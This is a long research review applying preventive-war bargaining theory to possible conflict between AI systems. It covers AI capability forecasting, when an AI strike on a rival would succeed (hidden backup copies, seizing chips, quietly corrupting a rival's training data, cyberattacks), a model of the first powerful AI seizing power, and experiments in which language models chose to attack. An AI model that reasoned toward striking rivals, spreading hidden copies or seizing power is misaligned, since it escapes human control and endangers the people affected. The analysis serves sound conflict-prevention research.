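*War or Peace?* reports two experiments on people from rival countries. Those who saw the relationship between their countries as competitive were more likely to strike first, mainly to defend themselves. Seeing the other side as a competitor seems to have made them expect aggression. The experiments concern preemption, but a forecast of a power shift could create similar fears. If A learns that B has predicted A's rise, A may expect B to attack and may decide to strike first.

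### The record of states

Expectations are hard to study because historical data usually record the power states had, which may differ from the power their leaders thought they would have. Bell and Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) addresses this with a statistical model of future power that estimates each state's future chance of winning a war against a given rival. When a state's expected chance rose, the rival became more likely to start a war against it.

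This supports the claim that foreseeable shifts raise the risk of preventive war. It is weaker evidence about the effect of forecast accuracy, because the expectations came from a statistical model and the leaders' own beliefs may have differed. A direct test would compare shifts that leaders predicted accurately with shifts of the same size that they predicted badly.

In *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, a doctoral dissertation at Vanderbilt University, Dong (2024) estimated how uncertain states were at the time about future military power, and used this to measure the uncertainty around each expected shift. Large expected shifts made states more likely to start wars, but the effect was weaker when the shifts were more uncertain.

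That is evidence that some uncertainty restrains declining states and that removing it could make them more aggressive. Risk aversion could explain the result, as could the hope of learning more before acting. Leaders may also give less weight to predictions they don't trust. Indifference to risk can't easily explain the result. In the example with A and B, only the average shift matters, so a wider range of possible shifts with the same average would not change B's decision.

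Schub studied a different influence on preventive conflict, the initial imbalance of power. He used one dataset of 113 cases in which a state had a rival with a nuclear program, and another of 16 large shifts in the capabilities of major powers. He measured relative strength by military spending and used a form of logistic regression designed for rare events. A change from near equality, as between Egypt and Iraq from 1976 to 2002, to an imbalance like that between the United States and Iraq from 1987 to 2000 raised the chance of preventive conflict by 21 percentage points from a baseline of 16 percent.

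If the same relationship held for AI systems, a forecast of a rival's growth would be most dangerous when the declining system was still far ahead. But these estimates are a weak guide to how AI systems would behave, and not only because machines differ from governments.

Large power shifts between great powers are rare. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, had only twelve cases from 1860 to 1945 to study. Lee argued that the declining state's military strategy was decisive. War was likely if it planned a fast campaign of maneuver, and peace if it planned a long war of attrition. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of an expected shift from the effect of the weapons and plans available at the time.

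Power is also hard to measure. According to PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, the standard ratio of national capabilities predicts dispute outcomes no better than guessing, though a machine-learning score built from the same data sources does better. Researchers who misjudge who would win today will have trouble estimating what a government should have expected the balance of power to be ten years later. Scholars have also rarely measured uncertainty, as Maryum Alam notes in *Uncertainty and International Conflict*.

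Schub warns that anticipated power shifts do not occur at random, and that the balance of power may affect whether a shift occurs at all. Debs and Monteiro argue that a state may abandon a visible buildup if it expects its rival to attack. If so, the data would leave out many of the shifts most likely to have caused a war, and make foresight look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

Finally, no government has ever predicted a rival's growth almost perfectly. Extending a trend from the middle of the accuracy range to the end would be risky because the effect of greater accuracy can change direction, as it does in both columns of the table of invented examples. Dong's finding is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect for AI systems, which might differ greatly from states in their patience, attitude to risk and ability to make binding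 promises.

### Reading goals as well as power

The examples so far assume that A will demand as much as its strength allows. B may be unsure of this, and its uncertainty can prevent a war much as uncertainty about A's growth can. Suppose the jump is certain, but there is an even chance that A will choose to leave B's share as it is. B's average loss is then the same as if the jump had a probability of one half, so B does not fight. If B knew A's goals, it would fight whenever A planned to demand more, which is half the time.

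B could learn little about those goals from A's past restraint. As Brandon Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, even a hostile state has reason to behave well while it is weak, because open hostility could provoke opposition that stops its rise. In the early 2000s, American observers could not tell whether China's cooperation reflected its aims or its need for a peaceful environment in which to grow.

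*Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder, 2019) presents a formal model in which a declining state has an alternative to assuming the worst and attacking. Neither side knows whether their interests conflict. The declining side can adopt limited containment, meaning measures short of war that slow its rival's rise, and does so even if the rival cooperates. A hostile rival then gains less from pretending to be friendly and is more likely to reveal itself, so continued cooperation becomes better evidence of friendly aims.

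For example, suppose a hostile A could either take 10 units now by acting openly, after which B would block its growth, or behave well, keep growing and gain 12 units later. It will behave well. If B slows A's growth by a quarter whatever A does, good behavior will bring a hostile A only 9 units, so it will take the 10 and reveal its aims while B is still strong enough to respond. The drawback is that a friendly A also loses a quarter of its growth.

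In Yoder's model, this evidence is good enough to dissuade the declining side from war even when the power shift is large. Preventive war remains rational only when the declining side knows that its rival's goals are incompatible with its own. *Putting Yourself Out There*, a more recent conference paper by Schram and Yoder, similarly argues that limited conflict can prevent a larger one and help adversaries build trust.

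Yoder, in *The Uncertainty of Decline*, suggests that a declining state could also learn about its rising rival by withdrawing from one region and watching what the rival does there without opposition. Similarly, B might stop guarding a block of shared hardware to see whether A seized it, though the hardware would have to be valuable enough to tempt a hostile A to reveal its hostility. In the four historical cases Yoder examined, leaders were mostly unaware that containment and withdrawal could give them this kind of information.

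If AI systems could read each other's goals well, they would have less need for such tests. Friendly systems could cooperate at once, without containing each other first. But a system that knew its rival was hostile would no longer have the doubt that made limited containment a sensible substitute for war. If it also knew that a large shift in power was coming, and neither side could make a binding promise, it would face the situation that Fearon and Powell describe. Better knowledge of goals would prevent some wars and cause others, and the total number of wars would again depend on what the systems had expected.

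Hostile systems could still gain from understanding each other. Yoder points out that once rivals know their aims conflict, they have reason to be honest about which issues matter most to them, because each wants concessions on those issues. In the 1960s, the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable. Two AI systems might find useful trades in the same way. If such trades raised the monthly value of peace from 100 units to 115, while the winner of a war still got only 80, A's chance of winning would have to rise by about 44 points to rule out a peaceful bargain. The 40-point jump would no longer be enough.

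## How large, fast and predictable power shifts between AI systems would be

The examples so far used invented jumps of 10 or 40 percentage points in A's chance of winning. Nobody has measured how much an upgrade changes one AI system's chance of defeating another in a war, because no such war has happened. Researchers have measured how quickly AI systems improve at tasks, which gives a rough idea of how large a lead can be and how soon another system can overtake it. Estimating the odds of winning from the size of a lead requires further assumptions, and most of the uncertainty comes from them.

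### What a lead of a few months amounts to

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

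At that pace, a system's horizon is 1.8 times as long as its rival's if it leads by three months, 3.2 times as long if it leads by six months, and 10 times as long if it leads by a year. When the leader can manage 27-hour tasks, a rival three months behind can manage 15-hour tasks and one six months behind can manage eight- or nine-hour tasks.

Rapid progress does not by itself shift power between two systems. If A and B both double their horizons every 3.6 months, a six-month lead remains a factor of 3.2 for as long as this continues. If A instead starts six months behind but improves twice as fast as B, it will draw level in six months and lead by a factor of 3.2 six months later. That year is little time for states to negotiate a treaty, but it may be enough for AI agents that can exchange proposals in seconds.

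Progress also comes in steps, because each new model arrives all at once. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimates of the time horizons of two Claude models released two and a half months apart, about five hours for the older and about 12 for the newer. Two developers with the same average pace could therefore take turns in the lead, and a system whose lead is temporary may have a reason to strike while it is ahead, as the earlier example showed.

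Current tests would struggle to detect a three-month lead. METR (2026) warned in March that its horizon estimates were often uncertain by a factor of 2 in both directions, because it had only about 230 tasks and none longer than 30 hours. Some errors matter less when comparing rivals, because if METR overestimates how long people need for a task, it will overrate every model that completes it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) found that systematic errors in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

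However, the same multiple can be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. It found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A threefold lead can therefore reflect a small or a large difference in ability.

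### From longer tasks to better odds

A longer time horizon does not translate directly into a better chance of winning a war. Likewise, there is no obvious way to convert scores on multiple-choice tests into odds of victory, as Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

Trying several conversions shows how much depends on the choice. Scholars of conflict use formulas called contest success functions to turn each side's strength into its chance of winning. In a common version, A's chance is *a*<sup>m</sup>/(*a*<sup>m</sup> + *b*<sup>m</sup>), where *a* and *b* are the two strengths and *m* reflects how much an advantage counts. The table uses the time horizon as the measure of strength, which is a large simplification.

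| Lead over the rival | Chance of winning if a lead counts for little (*m* = 1/4) | Chance if it counts in proportion (*m* = 1) | Chance if it counts for a lot (*m* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 3 months | 54 percent | 64 percent | 85 percent |
| 6 months | 57 percent | 76 percent | 97 percent |
| 12 months | 64 percent | 91 percent | 99.9 percent |

If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, patient agents cannot avoid it once the shift exceeds 25 percentage points. In the middle column, a rival that went from level to six months ahead would just exceed that threshold. In the left column even a year's lead would not reach it, while in the right column three months would be more than enough. Nobody knows which column is closest to a real conflict between AI systems, so B could predict A's time horizon almost perfectly and still have little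 idea how much power was about to shift.

Hardware further complicates the conversion. A time horizon describes what a model can do on one task, but the outcome of a conflict would also depend on how many copies each side could run. A system with half its rival's time horizon but ten times the computing capacity might well be stronger.

Test results may also overstate what AI systems can do in messier conditions. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. METR has added tasks that call for judgment to try to cover less tidy work. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none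 of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A war between AI systems would require both skill at attacking and judgment about whether to attack. An agent that breaks into a rival's software can usually check whether the intrusion worked, and AI systems improve fastest at tasks with that kind of feedback. The agent has no such check when it judges whether the rival has hidden backups or how it would respond. AI systems' ability to attack could therefore improve faster than their judgment about whether an attack is wise.

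### Whether one system could suddenly pull ahead

Goldstein's paper is about a war between AI systems and humanity, with AI as the rising side. He expects AI systems to gain power steadily as developers train them on more data and hardware, and abruptly when new abilities appear without warning. He adds that AI systems may improve AI, so each gain speeds up the next. Drawing on Levy, he notes that sudden shifts have often made war more likely, as when Russia completed the trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and when Czechoslovakia sold arms to Egypt in 1955.

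Steady gains from scale favor neither of two AI systems unless one can spend more. An unexpected ability or a faster research process is more worrying, because one system could get it first. There is some evidence of faster research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work, and Newsroom America reports its finding that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. A rival without that help would face the situation described earlier, in which a six-month lead disappears in six months. But METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

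Other recent data show progress speeding up rather than leaping overnight. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, though it warns that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have had the same speedup. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so in figures that OpenAI published about its models. A speedup is more dangerous if one side can keep it to itself, because when rivals copy an advance within a few months, everyone improves faster and relative power stays roughly where it was.

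Disputes over self-improvement are also hard to settle by compromise. Goldstein gives the example of humans and AI systems bargaining over whether the AI systems may improve themselves. Any deal that permits a little self-improvement also shifts power a little, which affects the next deal. Two AI agents negotiating over each other's upgrades would have the same difficulty.

### Why a large lead might win little

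A large lead in intelligence might bring only a modest military advantage, as Weisiger (2025) argues about states in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time. When Germany conquered France in 1940, it deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come. If the Allies had realized this sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. A more intelligent planner might have identified the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

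Weisiger also expects each side to adapt. In Ukraine, both armies have countered drones with jamming systems and nets. An AI system that could direct swarms of drones at superhuman speed would still need a constant supply of new ones. Nuclear weapons would still protect the states that have them, because a single missile that survived a first strike could do intolerable harm. Weisiger therefore thinks preventive war over advanced AI is unlikely, provided leaders see these limits. If they believe exaggerated claims about what AI can do, the competition could still become dangerous.

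Much of this reassurance depends on the parties being states. Two AI agents that shared computing capacity might have no nuclear deterrent, no territory to give up to gain time and no population to resist an occupier. They would fight mainly through computer networks, where Weisiger thinks a big AI advantage is most plausible. But he points out that even there, an attacker can't reliably reach a machine that is cut off from every network. An AI agent could protect a backup this way, but it could not disconnect all its machines and still use them to act in the world.

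His point about blind spots carries over better. Current AI systems solve very hard problems but fail at some basic ones, and a determined adversary could search for those failures. A weaker AI system might find just one and exploit it before its rival noticed. This is a reason to expect a lead to count for less than it does in the right-hand column of the table, and to expect surprises in both directions.

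### What a rival could forecast

Some parts of AI progress are very regular. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and track its loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Researchers have found that loss falls predictably as data and computing power grow by many orders of magnitude. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

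Trends in what models can do are regular too, but estimates of the trend keep changing. METR (2026) revised its tests in January, and its estimate of the doubling time for models' time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In November it estimated 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Over a year, those rates would multiply a time horizon by 4.6, 6.9 and 10, respectively.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is even for a well-informed person to use such trends. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance of it being between 15 and 40. By March she thought this was far too low, because a model released in February already seemed to have a horizon of about 12 hours, and she guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours. METR's November estimate of up to 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast than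 to her second. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks by then, and Cotra had predicted that METR would struggle to write tasks long enough to measure the best models.

Her January range of 15 to 40 hours covers about five months of progress at the current pace, which is longer than many of the leads that would matter in a conflict. A forecast of the gap between two rivals could be more accurate than a forecast for either one, because both would benefit from the same trends in chips and published research. But those trends do not help predict private discoveries, the kind of discovery most likely to shift power between them.

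AI systems are becoming good forecasters. Professional forecasters beat AI bots in contests run by the forecasting platform Metaculus in 2025, but AI systems have improved since then. An AI system might eventually predict a rival's growth at least as well as any human analyst. But even an excellent forecaster needs evidence, and the most useful evidence about AI development is often secret.

### What developers keep to themselves

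Outsiders have been wrong even about basic inputs, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability, so a rival that tried to predict Claude's progress by counting Anthropic's chips would have missed its main source. The LessWrong contributor backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that this undermines agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of hardware. Another user replied that Kaplan's claim covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

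Developers also have commercial reasons to keep rivals ignorant. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its assessment but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. OpenAI has been more open and has published figures on its pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki published them because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Laboratories also use models internally before releasing them, so a rival that tests only public models is testing older models than its competitor is using.

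Tests are also becoming too easy to measure the strongest models precisely. Cotra notes that the 12-hour estimate for the February model had a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved nearly every task METR could give it. An AI system that relied on such tests would therefore be less certain of a rival's abilities as the rival grew stronger.

Goldstein thinks that misjudgment of this kind is a separate cause of war. Humans and AI systems have never fought each other, so neither side would have past wars to learn from. They might also use different kinds of weapons, analyze evidence differently and act on very different time scales. He suspects that many people would be sure of victory because they could not imagine an AI system disobeying. Two AI systems would probably understand each other better than humans and AI systems would, especially if they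 came from similar training, but they would also have no past wars to learn from.

To prevent war, Goldstein recommends measuring AI abilities better and limiting how fast they grow. The two work best together, because better measurement reassures the declining side only if it shows that the loss of power will be small.

### Whether a strike would disable a rival

An accurate forecast of A's growth gives B little reason to attack if A could restart from a backup. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a superintelligent system could spread copies of itself through the internet much as computer viruses do. B would have to find every copy, including those on machines that were switched off or disconnected.

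The earlier example of two agents sharing computing capacity assumed that victory was final. War was then worth 4,800 units to B, and peace at most 3,664. But a hidden copy of A might return a year after B's victory and take everything back. If B put the chance of this above about 27 percent, B would prefer the best peace A could offer to war, even though A's chance of winning was about to rise by 40 percentage points.

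A surviving copy is much less of a threat if it has no hardware to run on. Large AI systems need specialized chips, which are scarce and hard to move, so an attacker that seized or destroyed A's hardware might not need to find its backups. Seizing the chips would preserve most of what the two sides were fighting over. Destroying them would increase the losses from war, and would be difficult if A had spread its work over many data centers in different countries. Whether a strike can work therefore depends largely on how easily A could obtain new hardware.

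A cyberattack would take few resources by comparison. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This shows that AI agents can already break into a real company's machines, but not that they could disable an AI system whose developer expected an attack and kept backups.

The victim of a cyberattack may not know who attacked it, or that anyone did. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. An AI agent in that position would overestimate its strength and might refuse a deal it ought to accept. But a hidden attack may have to be small, since A would notice if its main data centers stopped working. B could, for example, slow the growth of A by quietly corrupting A's training data, but this would be closer to repeated sabotage than to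 the single decisive war in the bargaining models.

### The first powerful system and its later rivals

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, look at the effectiveness of a strike in another way. They ask whether the first AI system capable of seizing power would prevent later ones from becoming a threat. All the parties that fight in their model are AI systems, and the leader attacks the others as soon as it can. The attack succeeds if the leader can prepare it before the next system has arrived and built a defense. In symbols, it succeeds if

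*T*<sub>attack</sub> < *T*<sub>lag</sub> + *T*<sub>defense</sub>,

where *T*<sub>lag</sub> is how far the second system is behind the first. How long each system takes to develop its abilities makes no difference in the basic model, because both take equally long.

If the lag averages 60 days, and an attack takes about 6 days and a defense about 3, the leader is almost certain to succeed. If the lag averages 15 days and an attack takes about 30, the leader's chance of success is about 0.3 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tend to expect the leader to win, partly because small investments in cybersecurity favor the attacker. When each side has time to find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, so the flaw the attacker found will still be open. With larger investments, the defender can find and repair most of the flaws and may gain the advantage.

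The leader in this model does not consider a deal, so *The Polarity Problem* says more about when a strike would work than about when a rational system would choose to strike. *Conflict*, a section of the Center for AI Safety's textbook, applies bargaining theory to AI agents and to humans facing AI. It notes that power shifts can give a party reason to attack first or to wait.

The model also assumes that the leader knows it is first. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defense takes 3, the leader must be more than 27 days ahead to succeed. At the current pace of progress, a 27-day lead is a difference of about 20 percent in time horizon, but METR's estimates can be wrong by a factor of 2. A leader that knew no more than METR could not tell whether its attack would work. More accurate information would lead it either to attack or to hold back, and a rival that was only slightly behind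 might want to prove how close it was.

### Doubts about a decisive advantage

The strongest motive for preventive war would be that a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues consider how states would respond to that prospect, with the United States and China as their main case. Some writers expect the first state with superintelligent AI to be able to dominate the world, perhaps by finding and destroying its rivals' nuclear submarines and missile launchers. Fearon, whose model underlies the argument for preventive war, doubts this because he thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. Others expect spies to steal the leader's methods before it could benefit much from them.

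Governments might not attack even if such an advantage were possible. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since nobody has seen it. They also find it hard to imagine either country starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. In support, they cite a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on preventive attack between states in the race for advanced AI, and a 2025 essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, which concludes that mutual sabotage of AI projects probably won't work.

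This restraint could disappear quickly. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if it could see its rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. A government that had ignored the danger while it was speculative might act once it was visible. Clear evidence would then make war more likely, as it does in the cases where agents stay at peace when they know only the odds.

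An AI system that was good at forecasting would be unlikely to dismiss a rival's rise just because the idea sounded like fiction. It would still have to work out whether being more capable would be enough to win a conflict, and it could not learn that from trends in test scores. It might rehearse attacks on copies of its own software, which would reveal weaknesses it shared with the rival but little about defenses the rival had built in secret.

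## What people and language models do when they foresee a loss of power

Historical records seldom show what leaders expected, and never what they would have done with a better forecast. In a laboratory, researchers can tell both players that power is about to shift, pay them according to the outcome, and count how often the declining player attacks. Few researchers have done this, and in *War and Peace*, Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) knew of only three earlier experiments with power shifts, one of them about competing for influence in a network.

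### A bargaining game with a known decline

The most direct test is an economics experiment in *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), in which students at Nanjing Audit University in China played a two-stage version of the bargain that Fearon and Powell analyzed. In each stage, a rising player offered a share of 10 tokens to a declining player, who either accepted or fought. A fight ended the game, cancelled any earlier division, cost each player 5 tokens and gave the winner 20. The declining player had an 80 percent chance of winning in the first stage but only a 30 percent chance in the second, and both players knew this. Only the declining player could start a fight, so any early attack was preventive rather than a preemptive response to fear of being attacked.

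Attacking in the first stage was worth 11 tokens on average (80 percent of 20, minus the cost of 5), and the rising player could offer at most 10 then. In the second stage, fighting would be worth only 1 token to the declining player, so the rising player would have no reason to add anything to a generous first offer. In theory, then, the declining player should always attack at once, but declining players in the experiment did so 56.6 percent of the time.

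Two other versions of the game should have been peaceful. In one, the declining player's first-stage chance of winning was 70 percent instead of 80, which made an attack worth 9 tokens, less than the rising player could offer. Declining players still attacked 41.0 percent of the time. The other version kept the original odds, but the computer held the rising player to a second-stage offer announced at the start. An offer of 11 tokens over the two stages would then have matched the value of an attack, yet declining players attacked 44.3 percent of the time.

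| Version of the game | Average value of attacking at once | Theory predicts | First-stage attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 tokens | war | 56.6 percent |
| Smaller power shift | 9 | peace | 41.0 percent |
| Binding promises | 11 | peace | 44.3 percent |
| Players can exchange messages | 11 | war | 28.9 percent |
| Same pair for all 20 rounds | 11 | war | 37.4 percent |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 7 | peace | 26.8 percent |
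| Fighting costs 1 token | 15 | war | 71.8 percent |

Attacks were less common both when the shift in power was smaller and when promises were binding, by more than chance would explain. So a foreseen loss of power caused some of the attacks when no binding promise could offset it. But the effect was only 12 to 16 percentage points, while theory predicts 100.

In the original game, rising players could announce a non-binding second-stage offer, but these announcements had no measurable effect on whether the other player attacked. The students seem to have understood their situation, and their caution was sensible because the average second-stage offer was about half a token.

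### Why people fought too little and too much

In the original game, a declining player who received the best possible offer could accept 10 tokens or attack. Attacking had an 80 percent chance of winning 15 tokens and a 20 percent chance of losing 5. That averages 11 tokens, only one more than the offer, so even mild caution would favor accepting. Ten tokens was also half of the total at stake, and some players may have accepted because an even split seemed fair. Declining players who received this offer attacked 46.8 percent of the time.

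The version with cheap fighting helps separate these explanations. An attack in that version won 19 tokens or lost 1, so caution was hardly a reason not to attack. Players whose power was declining attacked 65.2 percent of the time even when offered all 10 tokens. In the remaining third of cases, they gave up an average of 5 tokens by not attacking, which a sense of fairness or simple error could explain.

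Where theory predicts peace, many of the attacks followed offers that were too low. In the version with the smaller shift, about half of the first-stage offers were below 9 tokens, too little to buy peace, and nearly two-thirds of the attacks followed these offers. Binding promises make a sufficient offer possible, but rising players who could make them still offered less than 11 tokens in total 42 percent of the time, and more than half of the attacks followed such offers. These players earned no more than those who could not make binding promises, because they offered too little in some games and more than necessary in others.

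AI agents that calculated well would avoid many of these mistakes. They would know what to offer, so binding promises should help them more than they helped the students. They might also be less willing to accept an equal split when an attack was worth slightly more, which would make them attack more often in the original game. The students moved in that direction with practice. Across the original game and the version with the smaller shift, declining players became about 1.6 percentage points more likely with each round to attack after an offer of a given size. The overall attack rate stayed level because rising players learned to offer more.

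Some attacks are hard to explain as either good calculation or fairness. In the version with the smaller shift, a quarter of the declining players who were offered 10 tokens attacked instead, a gamble worth 9.

### Talk, repetition and the cost of fighting

Letting the players write to each other for two minutes before each round cut the attack rate to 28.9 percent, a larger reduction than binding promises achieved, even though nothing in the messages was enforceable. Some pairs agreed to take 5 tokens each in both stages, which required the declining player to trust a rival who would soon be stronger. Declining players attacked after 31 percent of 5-token offers when they could exchange messages and after 66 percent when they could not. People often keep promises they would gain by breaking, and they expect others to do so too. The bargaining models do not account for this, and it is an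 open question whether AI systems would behave the same way with each other.

Playing 20 rounds with the same partner also reduced attacks, to 37.4 percent. But the pairs tended to settle into a pattern, and an attack in one round made an attack in the next about 37 percentage points more likely.

The cost of fighting had the largest effect. When fighting cost 9 tokens, attacks became rare in later rounds, and declining players attacked only 7.8 percent of the time after an offer of 10. But they still punished smaller offers, even when 7 tokens should have been enough. Abbink and colleagues suggest that declining players were willing to pay to teach their rivals a lesson. If so, they succeeded, because nearly all rising players eventually offered 10.

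The students earned an average of about $10, and nobody could lose more than a few tokens in a round. The experiment also gave every player a perfect forecast, so it can't show whether they would have fought less if they had been unsure that their power would decline.

### Patience, shrinking prizes and hidden weapons

In Fearon's model, patient agents are more likely to fight a preventive war. The political scientist Dustin Tingley tested this prediction in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). In the game he used, one player proposes how to divide a resource, and the other either accepts or opts for a costly lottery in which the winner takes all of it. The proposer's odds of winning the lottery improve after the first period. After each period, the game continues with a fixed probability that both players know and that serves as a discount factor.

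Raising the chance that the game would continue led to more costly breakdowns, particularly once the players had some experience. Many earlier experiments, which used games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, had found the reverse. Tingley did not change how patient the players were by nature, but the result supports the concern about AI systems with long horizons. In both his experiment and that of Abbink and colleagues, people behaved more as the theory predicts once they had experience.

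Expectations about the prize matter as well as expectations about power. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, two players shared a sum of money equally in each of 21 periods unless one of them challenged the arrangement. A challenge wasted part of the money and divided the rest according to strength. One player's strength fell steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 while the other's rose from 0.2 to 0.8. In theory, players should have fought equally often whether the sum was growing, constant or shrinking. In practice, they fought most when it was shrinking and least when it was growing. This is mildly encouraging for AI systems, as long as computing capacity keeps expanding. However, a challenge did not stop the rival's rise. The stronger player challenged to get more money at once, so the experiment provides little evidence about prevention.

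Another experiment bears on whether rivals should be able to see each other's growth. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) let players accumulate weapons and found that deterrence was stronger when players could not observe each other's stocks, perhaps because a player who can't see the other's weapons has to assume that they exist. In Debs and Monteiro's model, visibility keeps the peace because a rising side that expects to be caught does not arm. The experiment concerns a later decision, whether to attack once arming is possible.

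People may also prefer slowing a rival down to fighting it. In *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, Dong and Huang (2026) have registered an experiment in which trade increases the total but speeds up the power shift, and the declining player can use sanctions to slow it. They expect the risk of war to be highest at a medium level of trade, where the shift is already large but sanctions are still weak.

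### Language models that can attack or hold back

Researchers have also begun to run such games with large language models (LLMs) as the players. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each period, two copies of a model chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The instructions ranked the outcomes from best to worst without giving numbers: attacking a passive rival, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

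Chupilkin compared this basic game with three variations. One had a third agent, in another the agents were told that the game would last exactly ten periods, and in the last they could post public messages. Each model played each version 20 times, for 320 games in all. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an attack.

| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known final period | Messages allowed |
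|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81 | 100 | 42.5 |

The variation with a known final period is the most relevant, because it changed only what the agents knew about the future. Every version stopped after ten periods at the latest, but the agents in the other versions didn't know that. When they did know, every game ended in an attack, including all 20 played by Sonnet, which had never attacked in the basic game. Many of the models' written explanations gave the textbook argument that both sides will attack in the last period because there is no future cooperation left to protect. That leaves nothing to protect in the ninth period either, and so on back to the first.

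There were 28 more wars than in the basic game, 9 of which began in the first period and 19 later. Some agents evidently cooperated for a while and attacked as the end approached.

Knowing that they would be able to exchange messages seems to have affected the agents more than anything the messages said. Nearly all the wars in both the basic game and the version with messages began in the first period, but agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on. Even so, the number of first-period wars fell from 51 in the basic game to 33 in the version with messages.

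This game differs from a true power-shift game. Neither agent's strength ever changes, and there are no offers, so a rising agent cannot compensate a declining one. An agent also gains by attacking first whatever its rival does, which makes the game a model of preemption, not prevention. Finally, a known final period removes future gains for both agents equally, whereas a power shift transfers some of them from one agent to the other. This last difference may be why the two kinds of experiment seem to give opposite results about the effect of the future. Tingley's players fought more when they expected to keep dealing with each other, while Chupilkin's agents fought more when they knew their dealings would end.

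The result shows that adding one true statement about the future to a language model's instructions can take it from never attacking to always attacking. Chupilkin lists shifting capabilities among the features that future experiments should add.

### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. The state that acted more aggressively in a turn usually gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game.

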